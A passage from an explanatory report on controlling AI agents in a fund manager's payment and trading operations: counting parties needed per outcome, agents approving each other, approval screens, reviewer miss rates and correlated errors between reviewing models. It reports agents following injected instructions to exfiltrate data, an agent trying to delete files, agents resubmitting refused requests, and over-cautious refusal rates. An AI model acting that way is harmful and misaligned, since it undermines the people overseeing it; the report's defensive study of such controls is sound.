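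Codex has another mode in which a second model, called Guardian, reviews requests in place of the user. The counts are the same as with user approval, because the method treats human and model reviewers alike. Guardian can also bring about 134 of the outcomes alone, and 104 of those are reads. A firm that appoints an approver should therefore check what the approver can do alone.

The name of a mode or role can be a poor guide to what an agent can do alone. OpenCode's Plan mode restricts the main agent's ordinary file editing, yet a single party can still bring about each of the 537 outcomes possible in Build mode. OpenCode's Explore helper, whose role is to look through code, can also bring about all 537 alone. Gemini's Plan mode removes the tool for running general commands, and the number of possible outcomes falls from 552 to 76. That tool gives access to databases, network services and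 deployment systems, so an agent with few tools can still have very wide authority.

The figures apply to particular versions of coding agents and would not carry over to a payment system. They may also be too favourable, because a route the researchers missed could lower the number of parties an outcome needs but could not raise it. A bank doing its own inventory can miss routes too, so a count of two would mean only that the bank has found no way for one party to bring about the change alone.

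### Counting the five outcomes

On paper, each of the fund manager's five outcomes needs two parties. A clerk enters new bank details and a supervisor approves them. A maker enters a payment and a checker releases it. A trader requests a higher limit and the head of risk decides. An accountant drafts an adjusting entry and the financial controller approves it. A programmer writes a change to the pricing software and a colleague reviews it.

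The firm now brings in an operations agent. An administrator gives it direct write access to the table of suppliers' bank details for a clean-up of old records, so it can change those details alone. It can enter payments through one service account and release them through another, which the firm created for the nightly payment file. It can also edit the pricing software and run the release tool, which installs whatever it receives without checking for approval.

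The agent can request a higher trading limit, but only the head of risk can approve one. It can draft an adjusting entry, but the ledger will not post the entry until a separate review agent, which has taken over the controller's check, approves it. The counts are now 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1, in the order of the original list, and the average is 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4.

| Outcome | On paper | After the agent gains access | Agents under one administrator count as one |
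|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New bank details | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Released payment | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Raised trading limit | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Adjusting entry | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Changed pricing software | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | **2.0** | **1.4** | **1.2** |

The share of outcomes realised is 100% throughout. As with Codex, the extra access has only reduced the number of parties needed to bring about outcomes the firm could already achieve.

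The rows are more useful than the average because they show what the firm has to fix. To require a second party for bank detail changes again, the firm has to close or guard every route that one party can use alone. A stricter approval screen would achieve nothing while the agent can write directly to the table.

The average also depends on which outcomes the firm lists. If it added five trivial outcomes that each need two parties, such as ordering stationery, the average would rise from 1.4 to 1.7, but the money would be no safer. Chen and colleagues weight all 599 outcomes equally for ease of comparison, and suggest weights for anyone with other priorities. Leaving out an important outcome does more harm than weighting it poorly. The firm's five outcomes don't include changing an approval rule or an agent's instructions, and a party that can do either may be able to bring about several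 of the five.

### Counting agents under one administrator as one party

The last column of the table differs from AuthorityLens, which counts each reviewing agent as a separate party no matter who controls it. Suppose Amira maintains the instructions for both the operations agent and the review agent, as she did for the approving agent in the Northfield payment. She could then bring about a false adjusting entry alone. If the firm counts her and her agents as one party, the adjusting entry needs one party instead of two, and the average falls to 1.2.

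Before the firm introduced the agents, Amira could bring about none of the five outcomes alone. Now she can bring about four, although her own permissions haven't changed. A review of staff access would miss this. That is the main reason to do the second count, which shows how many people would have to be dishonest or have their logins stolen.

The code-hosting company GitHub already applies part of this rule. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that when its coding agent, Copilot, finishes a task and asks the user for a review, the user's approval does not count towards the project's required approvals, so another reviewer has to approve the change. But GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (September 2026) describes a new setting, off by default, that lets Copilot's own review count as a required approval. If the fund manager turned it on and required only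 one approval, a programmer could change the pricing software without a second person seeing the change.

Agents can also share an administrator through their login system. According to Microsoft's *Agent identities*, an agent identity has no credentials of its own and obtains access through a shared template called a blueprint. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) notes that anyone who compromises a blueprint's credentials may affect every agent identity under it. If a requesting agent and an approving agent share a blueprint, the firm should count them as one party. Microsoft lets a firm record a human sponsor who is accountable for each agent, but the inventory should also list everyone who can change the agent's instructions or use its blueprint.

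Thieves have used human logins in the same way. Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, told customers about two cases in which attackers obtained operators' credentials with the authority to "create, approve and submit" messages. The attackers could therefore carry out every step, whatever separation those banks had on paper. With agents, this can happen without theft. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) observes that formal separation becomes self-approval wherever agents can approve one another.

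Neither count measures how well reviewers judge requests. Changing the trading limit still takes two parties in the last column, and it would even if the head of risk approved every request unread, as Barings' managers in London did with Leeson's requests for money. Chen and colleagues supplied the approvals themselves during their tests, so they measured whether an outcome needed a reviewer's consent, not whether the reviewer would have refused. They acknowledge that people accept most of the permission prompts they see.

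### Agents that can authorise themselves or sway their approver

An approver may also be separate from the requestor but depend on it for information. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a formal way to search for such dependence. "Least autonomy" extends least privilege by also limiting the authority that can arise when an agent's permissions combine with those of other agents it can influence.

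The theory begins with the firm's list of gates, showing which approval powers can release which resources. Gates(U, V) is true if agent U holds an approval power that can release something agent V has access to. If Gates(U, U) is true, the agent can authorise itself, as with the operations agent, which can both enter and release a payment. Parisel reports this as a separation-of-duty concern rather than as collusion, which requires two distinct agents.

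Collusion in this theory is a property of the permissions and needs no intent. It takes three forms:

- **Authorisation composition:** U can approve V's access and can also influence V, so U may be able to steer the action that it approves.
- **Decision manipulation:** V needs U's approval and can influence U, for example by writing the evidence that U reads.
- **Cross-domain exposure:** one agent can influence another, and their combined reach covers two areas that the firm's policy keeps apart.

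One agent can influence another if it can write to a place that the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel treats messages as influence in both directions, because even a reply to an instruction can carry instructions of its own. To keep the analysis to serious cases, he retains a link only if the two agents' powers are far enough apart in the organisation. The distance between two different resources is

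distance = sensitivity multiplier × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the lowest unit that contains both resources, counting the whole organisation as zero, and the multiplier runs from 1 to 2.

In Parisel's example, one agent handles wire transfers in the finance division and another reads a release manifest in engineering. The lowest unit that contains both is operations, at depth 1, and the multiplier is 1.75, so the distance is 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875. Parisel sets the threshold at exactly this value, and the link stays. The wire-transfer agent also writes to a queue that authorises access to the manifest, and the engineering agent reads that queue, so the pair is a case of authorisation composition.

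A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions. The distance between any two actions an agent can reach, directly or through other agents, must stay within a budget. The firm must have explicitly allowed every link of influence, and no pair of agents may meet the definition of collusion. The wire-transfer and engineering agents both stay within their budget of 0.5, so each would pass a review on its own.

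The threshold is too high for a back office. Two agents whose powers all lie within the finance division can be at most 2 × 1/32 = 0.0625 apart, well below 0.21875. A payments agent could write all the evidence that its approving agent reads, and the analysis would still not link them. The test for self-authorisation does not use the threshold, so it would still catch the operations agent. To catch pairs, a firm would have to lower the threshold or examine every requestor and approver directly.

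Parisel presents a positive result as a reason for review, not as proof that anything has gone wrong. The model is static, so it leaves out conditional approvals and the order of events. Somebody also has to keep its map of resources and gates accurate. A lower threshold would also flag many ordinary arrangements, because nearly every approver reads something the requestor wrote, starting with the request. The firm then has to check, for each pair, whether the approver also sees evidence the requestor cannot edit, such as the custodian's statement.

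## Deciding which actions a person must approve

The fund manager's operations agent can cause three costly outcomes on its own. Having a person approve everything it does would be the simplest fix, but checking 1,200 payments an hour at two minutes each would take 40 people. The firm therefore has to choose which actions a person must approve. It should also find out how often that person would catch a bad one.

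### Size, reversibility and novelty

A firm can sort proposed actions by size, by how easily it could undo them, and by how far they depart from what the agent has done before.

Size means the most the firm could lose through the action, which often differs from the amount on the request. Changing a supplier's bank details moves no money, but if the firm pays that supplier £600,000 a year, the change puts all of it at risk until somebody notices. The firm also has to add up related requests, or the agent that split a $96,000 payment into ten would count as having taken ten small actions.

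Reversibility depends on how much the firm could recover and how quickly it would have to act. An accountant can cancel a wrong ledger entry with an opposite one, with almost no harm done if nobody has relied on the figures yet. A payment to an outsider is much harder to get back, because the recipient has to agree or a court has to order it. A mistaken share purchase falls in between, because the firm can sell the shares, but only at the market price. Reversing an action does not always reverse its consequences. The firm can reinstall the old pricing software in minutes, but that does not undo the purchases of clients who bought into the fund at the wrong price that morning.

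Novelty matters because a firm's trust in an agent is based on what it has seen the agent do. A hundred correct payments to British suppliers are weak evidence that the agent will get its first payment in yen right. A thief can also make a new account look familiar by having the agent send it £10 before asking for £48,000. The firm should therefore judge the account and the amount together, so that an account that has only received £10 still counts as new for a payment of £48,000.

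The fund manager might sort some typical actions like this. The amounts are invented, and another firm could reasonably draw the lines elsewhere.

| Proposed action | Most the firm could lose | Can the firm undo it? | New? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New bank details for a supplier | £600,000 a year | Not once money has gone | Yes | Approve singly |
| First payment to a new supplier | £9,000 | Rarely | Yes | Approve singly |
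| Write-off of 1,000 missing shares | £20,000 | Yes, if somebody notices | Yes | Approve singly |
| New version of the pricing software | Compensation to every client who dealt | The software, but not the deals | Yes | Approve singly |
| 40 payments to established suppliers | £160,000 | Rarely | No | Approve as a batch |
| Correction of a rounding difference | £4 | Yes | No | Check a sample afterwards |
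| Share order within the fund's mandate | Part of £200,000 | At the market price | No | Leave to limits |

The write-off needs a person's approval even though it is fairly small and easy to reverse, because it removes the difference that would have led anyone to reverse it.

Batch approval saves time because the reviewer checks the total and the items that stand out instead of studying each payment. This works only when the items are alike. One payment with an altered account number is easy to miss among 40, so the firm should have any item with a new account or an unusual amount approved individually.

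If a person examines one in 20 actions after they are completed, a single bad action has a 5% chance of being examined. If an agent repeats the same mistake 100 times, the chance that at least one instance is examined is 99.4% (1 − 0.95^100). Sampling therefore suits the small, reversible, recurring errors that agents are prone to, but it is a poor defence against one large theft.

The share order is covered by standing limits, which are advance approvals for all actions within stated bounds, because the price could move while a person decided whether to approve it.

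A gate, which is a fixed-rule program outside the AI model, should categorize each proposed action and then allow, refuse or escalate it. However the categories are defined, the agent should not choose between them, because an agent with an invoice to pay and a deadline to meet may well describe the payment as routine. The gate should use the firm's own records, such as the payment history of the account number, and ignore the agent's description. If it can't find a fact it needs, it should treat the action as new.

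### Triggers for approval and the regulators' doubts

Regulators now ask for something similar. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, published draft guidance on how financial firms should adopt AI. For agents that carry out transactions, the draft mentioned human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value. It also suggested human approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside the agent's original scope. These triggers cover size and novelty. The draft warned that an agent's unauthorised actions may be difficult or impossible to put right, which is a good reason to also require approval for actions that are hard to reverse.

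The board published its final report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*, on 15 October. It strengthened the advice on agents, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval, and oversee higher-risk uses more intensively. The report contains 12 voluntary practices, which DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists. In one of the report's case studies, a large life insurer found in testing that its agents could be manipulated into trying to enter systems they had no authority to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

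The board also dropped a suggestion from the June draft that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final text instead says that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This difference matters when setting approval thresholds. A manager will often raise a clerk's limit after six months of handling payments well, assuming the clerk now understands what the payments are for. The same record from an agent is evidence only about the kinds of request it has handled.

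Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board had questioned the value of keeping a human in the loop and suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more. In its June draft, the board listed the belief that human involvement ensures effective oversight among common misconceptions. It also noted that people cannot practically monitor agents' decisions in real time as firms use more agents. The board considers oversight meaningful only if the people doing it have the ability, authority and incentive to step in.

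These doubts are a reason to ask for approval sparingly, but not to drop it, because accountability works mostly after the event. Being accountable for losses gives a senior manager a reason to build good controls, but it doesn't stop a payment that is about to go out. An action the firm cannot undo is best checked before it happens.

### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

An approver can refuse a request only if something about it looks wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies forbidden requests that look ordinary. In its example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent follows instructions hidden in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send the file to the auditor.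 The user has allowed the agent to send files and has approved this recipient, and the file name is ordinary. The request is forbidden because the file's contents came from the raw invoice rows, which the agent copied several steps earlier.

Payments can go wrong in the same way. Suppose an agent reads an email that appears to come from Northfield, the supplier from the earlier example, and adds a second bank account to Northfield's record. A clerk approves the change in a batch of address corrections. The next day the agent marks an overdue invoice as urgent and asks to pay Northfield £48,000. The approver sees a genuine invoice for the right amount from a supplier the firm has paid 20 times, and she would have to know about the email to see the problem.

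Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen for such cases. A monitor records what the agent's tools actually did, without relying on the agent's account. When the agent makes a file from other files, the monitor gives the new file the history of all of them, including any from which the agent may have copied nothing. Before an action with outside consequences, the monitor works out the combined effect. The screen then shows the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action awaiting approval, and a short statement of the combined effect, with links to the recorded events behind it. In the invoice example, the reviewer would read that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. The statement does not label the request a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the request with the restriction.

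### How often people approve bad requests

Hossain and colleagues tested the screen on 80 volunteers in four groups of 20, and each group used a different screen. Every volunteer decided on six legitimate and six malicious requests, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary prompt with a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
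| The same, plus the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same, plus the original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People approved 55% of the bad requests with an ordinary prompt and 24.2% with the consequence display. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, since 22.5 points of the 30.8-point fall had already happened by the third screen. The third screen and the consequence display presented the same facts in different arrangements, and the evidence that the arrangement mattered is weak. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence display reduced approvals by a further 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. A firm that gave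 its approvers a complete log would probably get most of the benefit, but it is uncertain whether rearranging the facts would add to it.

The display saved about five seconds a decision compared with the log. It did not help with one of the harder kinds of request, in which the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. Both groups approved 7 of 30 of these requests. A single statement may be too short to explain such a chain.

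The study's volunteers were unpaid people from social media, not bank staff, and they worked for about 20 minutes. A payments officer knows what a normal invoice looks like and could lose their job over a mistake, which should help them catch bad requests. But half of the requests in the study were malicious, while a payments officer may go weeks without seeing one and get used to clicking "approve", which should make them miss more. The study can't show which effect would be larger.

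Even so, the figures suggest that a second check catches fewer errors than is usually assumed. In the earlier example, the checker missed one wrong payment in ten, and one payment in 2,000 went out wrong. That rises to about one in 830 if the checker misses 24.2% of wrong payments, and about one in 360 if it misses 55%, the rate with the ordinary prompt.

Reviewers would also refuse many good requests by mistake. Suppose they see 600 requests an hour, of which 0.5%, or three, are bad. At the rates for the consequence display, they would refuse two or three bad requests an hour and about 85 good ones, so only about one refusal in 40 would be correct. In practice, reviewers would soon learn that nearly every request is good and refuse fewer, which would let more bad requests through.

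Hossain and colleagues also tested their monitor without any people, as a gate that blocked any action it classified as a violation or as uncertain. With one agent, the number of malicious runs that ended in harm fell from 52 of 120 to 6, and with another from 58 to 7. Each agent also finished four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. These were simulated tasks with small language models, so the rates would not carry over to a bank. When the researchers hid some of the agent's activity from the monitor, blocking every uncertain case cut the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%. They suggest having the gate block violations that the rules can establish and send uncertain cases to a person, noting what evidence is missing. That seems a better use of people than having them confirm what the rules can already settle.

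### How many reviewers the firm needs

At 33.2 seconds per decision, one reviewer handles about 108 requests an hour (3,600 ÷ 33.2). An agent that sends 600 requests an hour would need five to six reviewers working without pause. If they spend 45 minutes of each hour on decisions and the rest on breaks and questions, the firm would need eight.

Even eight reviewers may be too few, because 33.2 seconds is a median and staffing depends on the mean. If one request in 20 needed a ten-minute phone call to a supplier, the median would hardly change, but the mean would rise to about 62 seconds. The firm would then need more than ten reviewers working without pauses.

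Sorting the requests first lets fewer reviewers spend more time on the important ones. Suppose the gate sends 30 of the hour's 600 requests for single approval, puts 120 into six batches of 20, and leaves 450 to be controlled by limits, with one in 20 of those checked later. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each single request, ten on each batch and one on each sampled action, each hour of requests takes just under four hours to review. Four reviewers could therefore spend five minutes on each request that needs single approval. Without sorting, six reviewers would have had about half a minute for every request. A firm could also give some of the checking to a second AI agent, though that has its own problems.

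### Two errors at Citi

Two mistakes at the US bank Citigroup show experienced staff approving things they did not intend. No AI agent was involved in either.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority described a trading error in final notices to Citigroup Global Markets, the bank's London trading firm, in May 2024. On 2 May 2022, a trader there meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value, which created a basket worth $444 billion. The firm's systems blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in slices over the day, which had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the order.

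Before the order went out, the trader saw a pop-up warning with 711 messages. Only the first 18 lines were visible, and the trader could dismiss it without scrolling through the rest. The firm had no block that would have rejected the whole basket, and its real-time monitoring was slow to pass on the alarm. The block that did work was automatic, but the warning relied on the attention of the person who had just made the mistake. The basket was more than 7,000 times its intended size, so even a crude rule about unusual amounts would have sent it to someone else for approval.

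In the second case, the bank did have other people check the payment. In August 2020 Citibank was handling payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. According to Judge Jesse Furman's ruling in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021), staff had to enter the payment in the bank's loan software as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and direct the principal to an internal account. That meant overriding three settings, but the maker, who entered the payment, changed only one. A checker and then a senior manager approved the transaction, and Citibank sent the lenders almost $900 million, most of it the bank's own money.

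All three people believed that one setting was enough. At the earlier example's error rates, a second approver should cut wrong payments from one in 2,000 to one in 20,000, provided the approvers' misses are independent. Here the misses had the same cause, so the second approver added nothing. The software warned that money would leave the bank, but not how much. That warning was consistent with the interest payment the staff expected.

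Some lenders returned their share of the money, but others kept about $500 million, and Furman ruled that they could keep it. An appeals court overturned his ruling in September 2022, in *Citibank v. Brigade Capital Management*, more than two years after the payment.

### What the approver sees

Both mistakes would have been much easier to catch if the screen had shown what the action would do next to what the person intended. The Revlon screen would have shown the total about to leave the bank beside the $7.8 million of interest due, and the basket screen would have shown $444 billion beside the $58 million the trader had planned to sell. These comparisons don't need AI, but they do need a record of the intention that was made separately from the mistaken entry. When an agent is acting, that record could be the invoice, the portfolio manager's instruction or the user's original request.

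A useful approval screen for the £48,000 payment to Northfield would show the payee, the amount and the full account number. Above the buttons, it would show that the account was added yesterday based on an email and has never received a payment. The approver could open the email from there. If the firm has no record of where the account number came from, the screen should show that the source is unknown. The most serious point should come first, where the approver can see it without scrolling.

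Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers will come to rely on such a summary, and that a confidently worded but wrong one could lead them to approve something they would have questioned in a raw log. The agent therefore must not have access to the program that writes the summary. The firm also has to use the approval token to ensure that the action does not change after the approver has seen it.

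### When nobody answers, or the agent asks again

Approvers are sometimes unavailable. If a request waits too long, the system should fail closed, meaning that it refuses an action when it cannot complete a check. If the system instead approved unanswered requests, an agent could get any action approved by submitting it when no approver is working, such as at night.

Refusing an action can sometimes be unsafe. The trader at Citigroup limited the damage by cancelling the order, and a firm would not want an agent's request to cancel a runaway order to expire while waiting for approval. Actions that only reduce the firm's exposure can usually go ahead without approval, within limits. For other actions, the firm should decide in advance who takes over if the first approver doesn't respond, and what happens to a payment with a legal deadline if nobody responds.

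Agents also resubmit requests that a reviewer has refused. If each reviewer approves 24.2% of bad requests and an agent sends the same bad request to three reviewers in turn, the chance that at least one approves it is 56% (1 − 0.758^3), assuming that they judge independently. This is a realistic risk, because OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up in the July incident. A refusal should therefore apply to the payment, however the agent rewords the request, and any later reviewer should see the earlier refusal and the reason for it. The firm can also cap the number of requests waiting at once, so that the agent has to stop when reviewers fall behind and they don't feel pressure to hurry through a growing queue.

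### Testing the reviewers with planted requests

A firm can test its reviewers by planting bad requests among the real ones. Airports test security staff this way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-ray scans of harmless bags. In the payment system, a tester would create a request with, say, an altered account number, and the gate would block it even if the reviewer approved it. The Financial Stability Board's June draft suggested a simpler test: investigating people who consistently approve whatever an agent recommends. But a reviewer may approve everything because none of the requests were bad, and planting some lets the firm distinguish that reviewer from one who fails to catch bad requests.

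The results need careful reading. Suppose a reviewer catches all 30 planted requests. If her true miss rate were 9.5%, she would still have about a one in 20 chance of a perfect score, since 0.905^30 is about 0.05. So 30 out of 30 is compatible with missing nearly one bad request in ten. The general formula, at 95% confidence, is

highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

where n is the number of planted requests and the reviewer has missed none. Showing a miss rate below 5% takes 59 planted requests without a miss, and below 1% it takes 299. If each reviewer gets one planted request an hour, 30 take about four working days and 299 take about seven and a half weeks. A firm can pool the results of several reviewers to get there sooner, but the pooled figure could hide one person who approves everything.

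Planting fake requests also gives reviewers who know about them a reason to keep looking. However, the fakes take up reviewers' time, and they lose their value as tests if reviewers learn to recognise them. Testers should therefore vary the faults and include some that build up over several steps, since the consequence display did not help with those. A good score covers only the kinds of fault that the testers planted, so a reviewer who spots every altered account number may still approve a genuine-looking invoice from a supplier owned by Amira's brother.

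## Using a second AI agent as the approver

Even after sorting its agent's requests, the fund manager needs four people to review those that arrive each hour, and they go home in the evening. A second AI agent could do much of that work. It could review 600 requests an hour through the night, and it would read a long warning in full, whereas the Citigroup trader saw only the first 18 lines of one.

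Microsoft's *Single agent or multiple agents*, a guide for companies that build agents, recommends using several agents where work crosses a compliance boundary, such as at a financial firm where one agent prepares transactions and another validates them. For most other work, it suggests trying a single agent first, because one agent can often switch between roles such as planner and reviewer. Using one agent saves money on ordinary tasks, but an agent that switches from requestor to approver keeps all of the requestor's logins and assumptions.

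The reviewing agent is also supposed to be cheap, but its cost depends on the model. Qishuai Jing tested three commercial models for *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, and each decision cost 22 cents on average. At that price, 600 requests an hour would cost $132, about the same as four clerks at $33 an hour. The most expensive model cost roughly 400 times as much as the cheapest for the same task, so a firm could pay far less if a cheap model were accurate enough.

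### Two agents that miss the same things

Suppose somebody sends the firm forged invoices. The payments agent should spot them, and the reviewing agent should reject any it misses. Each agent alone misses 10% of forgeries. If their misses are independent, the firm pays 1% of the forged invoices.

The correlation between their misses, r, measures how far they coincide. It is 0 if the agents miss the same forgeries only as often as chance would produce, and 1 if they miss exactly the same ones. For two agents that each miss a fraction p, the definition is

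r = (share both miss − p²) ÷ p(1 − p)

and rearranging it gives

share both miss = p² + r·p(1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and r = 0.5, forgeries get past both agents 5.5% of the time (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09), so the firm now pays 55 of the 1,000 forged invoices. The reviewing agent still catches 90% of all forgeries, but only 45% of those the payments agent has let through, which in practice are the only ones it sees. A firm that tests its reviewing agent separately would therefore overestimate how many forgeries it will catch in use.

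Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general version for agents with different miss rates:

share both miss = p₁p₂ + r·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

If the firm halves the reviewing agent's miss rate to 5% and the correlation r stays at 0.5, both agents miss 3.8%. If it instead halves r to 0.25 and leaves the miss rates unchanged, both miss 3.3%. Halving the reviewer's miss rate therefore helps about as much as halving the correlation here. Accuracy also limits the joint miss rate, which can never exceed the more accurate agent's own miss rate.

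### How much models' errors overlap

Running the two agents on models from different families, meaning different developers' product lines, is the obvious way to lower r, but in one test it barely changed how often both models accepted a false claim. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models from five families judge whether claims were true. The correlation between two models' errors fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, but with a second method of measurement it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

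Those figures come from small classifiers that the researchers trained to read the models' internal activity. When the researchers used the models' own yes-or-no answers instead, the average pair accepted 30.2% of the false claims together, partly because the models said yes too often, which is a bad tendency in an approver. Correcting for that tendency lowered the figure to 13.3%.

Commercial models show a similar pattern. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models from nine companies on a mixed set of questions and a harder set. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families how paired sentences relate to each other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The table applies the formula to each correlation, assuming each agent misses 10% of bad requests.

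| Test | r, same family | r, different families | Both miss, same family | Both miss, different families |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gorbett and colleagues, true or false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 | 5.8% | 5.1% |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 | 4.6% | 4.4% |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 | 4.9% | 4.5% |

Independent agents would both miss 1%. Changing the family gets the firm only a small part of the way there.

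Kohli also worked out how many independent votes a panel of models is worth:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine models with an average error correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent votes. AuthorityLens would count a requesting agent and a reviewing agent as two parties because both must consent, but by this measure two models with the same correlation are worth only 1.4 votes. Even when all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the same material, so people also share errors, but less than the models do.

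Models from different suppliers can still make the same mistakes. In Kohli's panel, each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most similar pair. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any link between them. The same study found more overlap in errors between more accurate models, which suggests that better models alone will not solve the problem.

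Adding a third or fourth reviewing agent soon stops helping. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 companies, and all 67 failed on the same 17. That is 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the share expected from the correlations between pairs of models.

The overlap may be larger in tasks that require a forecast, such as valuing an illiquid holding. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. GPT-4o is now an old model. The correlations are also between the sizes of errors, so they can't be used in the formula for misses.

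None of these tests involved invoices, and part of the overlap arises because some questions are hard for everybody. A firm would do better to measure its own pair of agents. Gorbett and colleagues found that the share of false claims both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% depending on the pair and the material, so the model families are a poor guide to how a particular pair will perform. The firm can plant forged invoices, as it did to test its human reviewers, and count how many get past both agents. Showing a joint miss rate below 1% takes 299 forged invoices, which the agents could check in half an hour, compared with weeks for a human reviewer.

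### Telling a model to be careful

Strict instructions may not make up for shared errors. Jing told Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra to require explicit approval before any dangerous operation. Each model judged 150 requested computer operations five times. Some operations were harmless, some were openly dangerous, such as deleting protected files, and others disguised a dangerous operation. The models permitted the openly dangerous operations in 349 of 447 usable answers (78.1%).

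That figure overstates how badly the models would perform in a well-run firm. Jing counts an answer of "ask for confirmation" as permission, assuming the agent would then confirm its own request. If a person were asked instead, they would stop some of these operations. But GPT-6 Astra never refused anything outright, and it treated "please execute this" as sufficient authorisation.

The other two models were also often too cautious. Claude Opus 5 asked for confirmation on 28.0% of harmless operations, and DeepSeek's model on 62.7%. At those rates, people would have to review 168 or 376 of every 600 harmless requests. If 600 arrived each hour and each review took half a minute, the larger number would keep three or four reviewers busy, so the firm would still need nearly all its reviewers.

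The models were also inconsistent, with repeated runs of the same case agreeing only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, even with the setting that should make answers most repeatable. An agent could therefore resubmit a refused payment unchanged and get it approved by the same reviewer. It is even more important with AI reviewers that a refusal apply to the payment itself, as it already does with the firm's human reviewers.

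### What the reviewing agent reads

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as reviewers of share orders. The test used 256 orders that an AI trader had submitted in a simulated market, half of which the market's fixed rules had rejected. The models were given different information and had to decide whether each order was acceptable.

Claude Fable approved 8 of the 128 bad orders when it saw only the rules, the trader's position and the order. Adding the trader's explanation raised this to 19. Also instructing it to explicitly check the order reduced the number to 2. It didn't refuse any good orders in any of the three versions.

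The other three models approved between 12% and 20% of the bad orders without the explanation, and neither the explanation nor the checking instruction clearly changed their approval rates. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved 14.2% even after the researchers told it that the market's rules had rejected the order.

All the bad orders that got past the models exceeded the trader's cash, holdings or borrowing limits. A gate can calculate all of these limits exactly, so a firm has no reason to leave them to a model's judgement. The reviewing agent is more useful for material that fixed rules cannot process, such as an email that asks for a change of bank details.

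Luo and colleagues also had the four models look for market manipulation in 900 simulated trading records. They scored each model with F1, which combines the share of its alarms that were right with the share of bad records it found. The models scored between 60.6% and 70.9%. Hand-written rules scored 70.0%, and logistic regression, a simple statistical method, scored 89.2% after training on 900 labelled examples. The models had no such training, and few firms have 900 confirmed cases of fraud to learn from. Still, a firm with good records of its past errors should try a statistical checker, which may also make different mistakes from a language model.

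The models scored 8 to 18 points higher when the trading accounts' names revealed their roles, which means the models relied partly on labels. A reviewing agent with the same weakness might check a payment less carefully if the requestor had marked it as routine.

### Who feels responsible for the whole

A reviewing agent can also do its own job properly but leave the overall result to somebody else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager agent divided a programming job among eight others. One job was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a target for catching cases and a limit on costs. No software could meet both, so the agents had to choose which to favour.

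A firm can't tell from one task how a team of agents will behave on another. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases that the software caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points with two other Claude models and five points or less with another two. On a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

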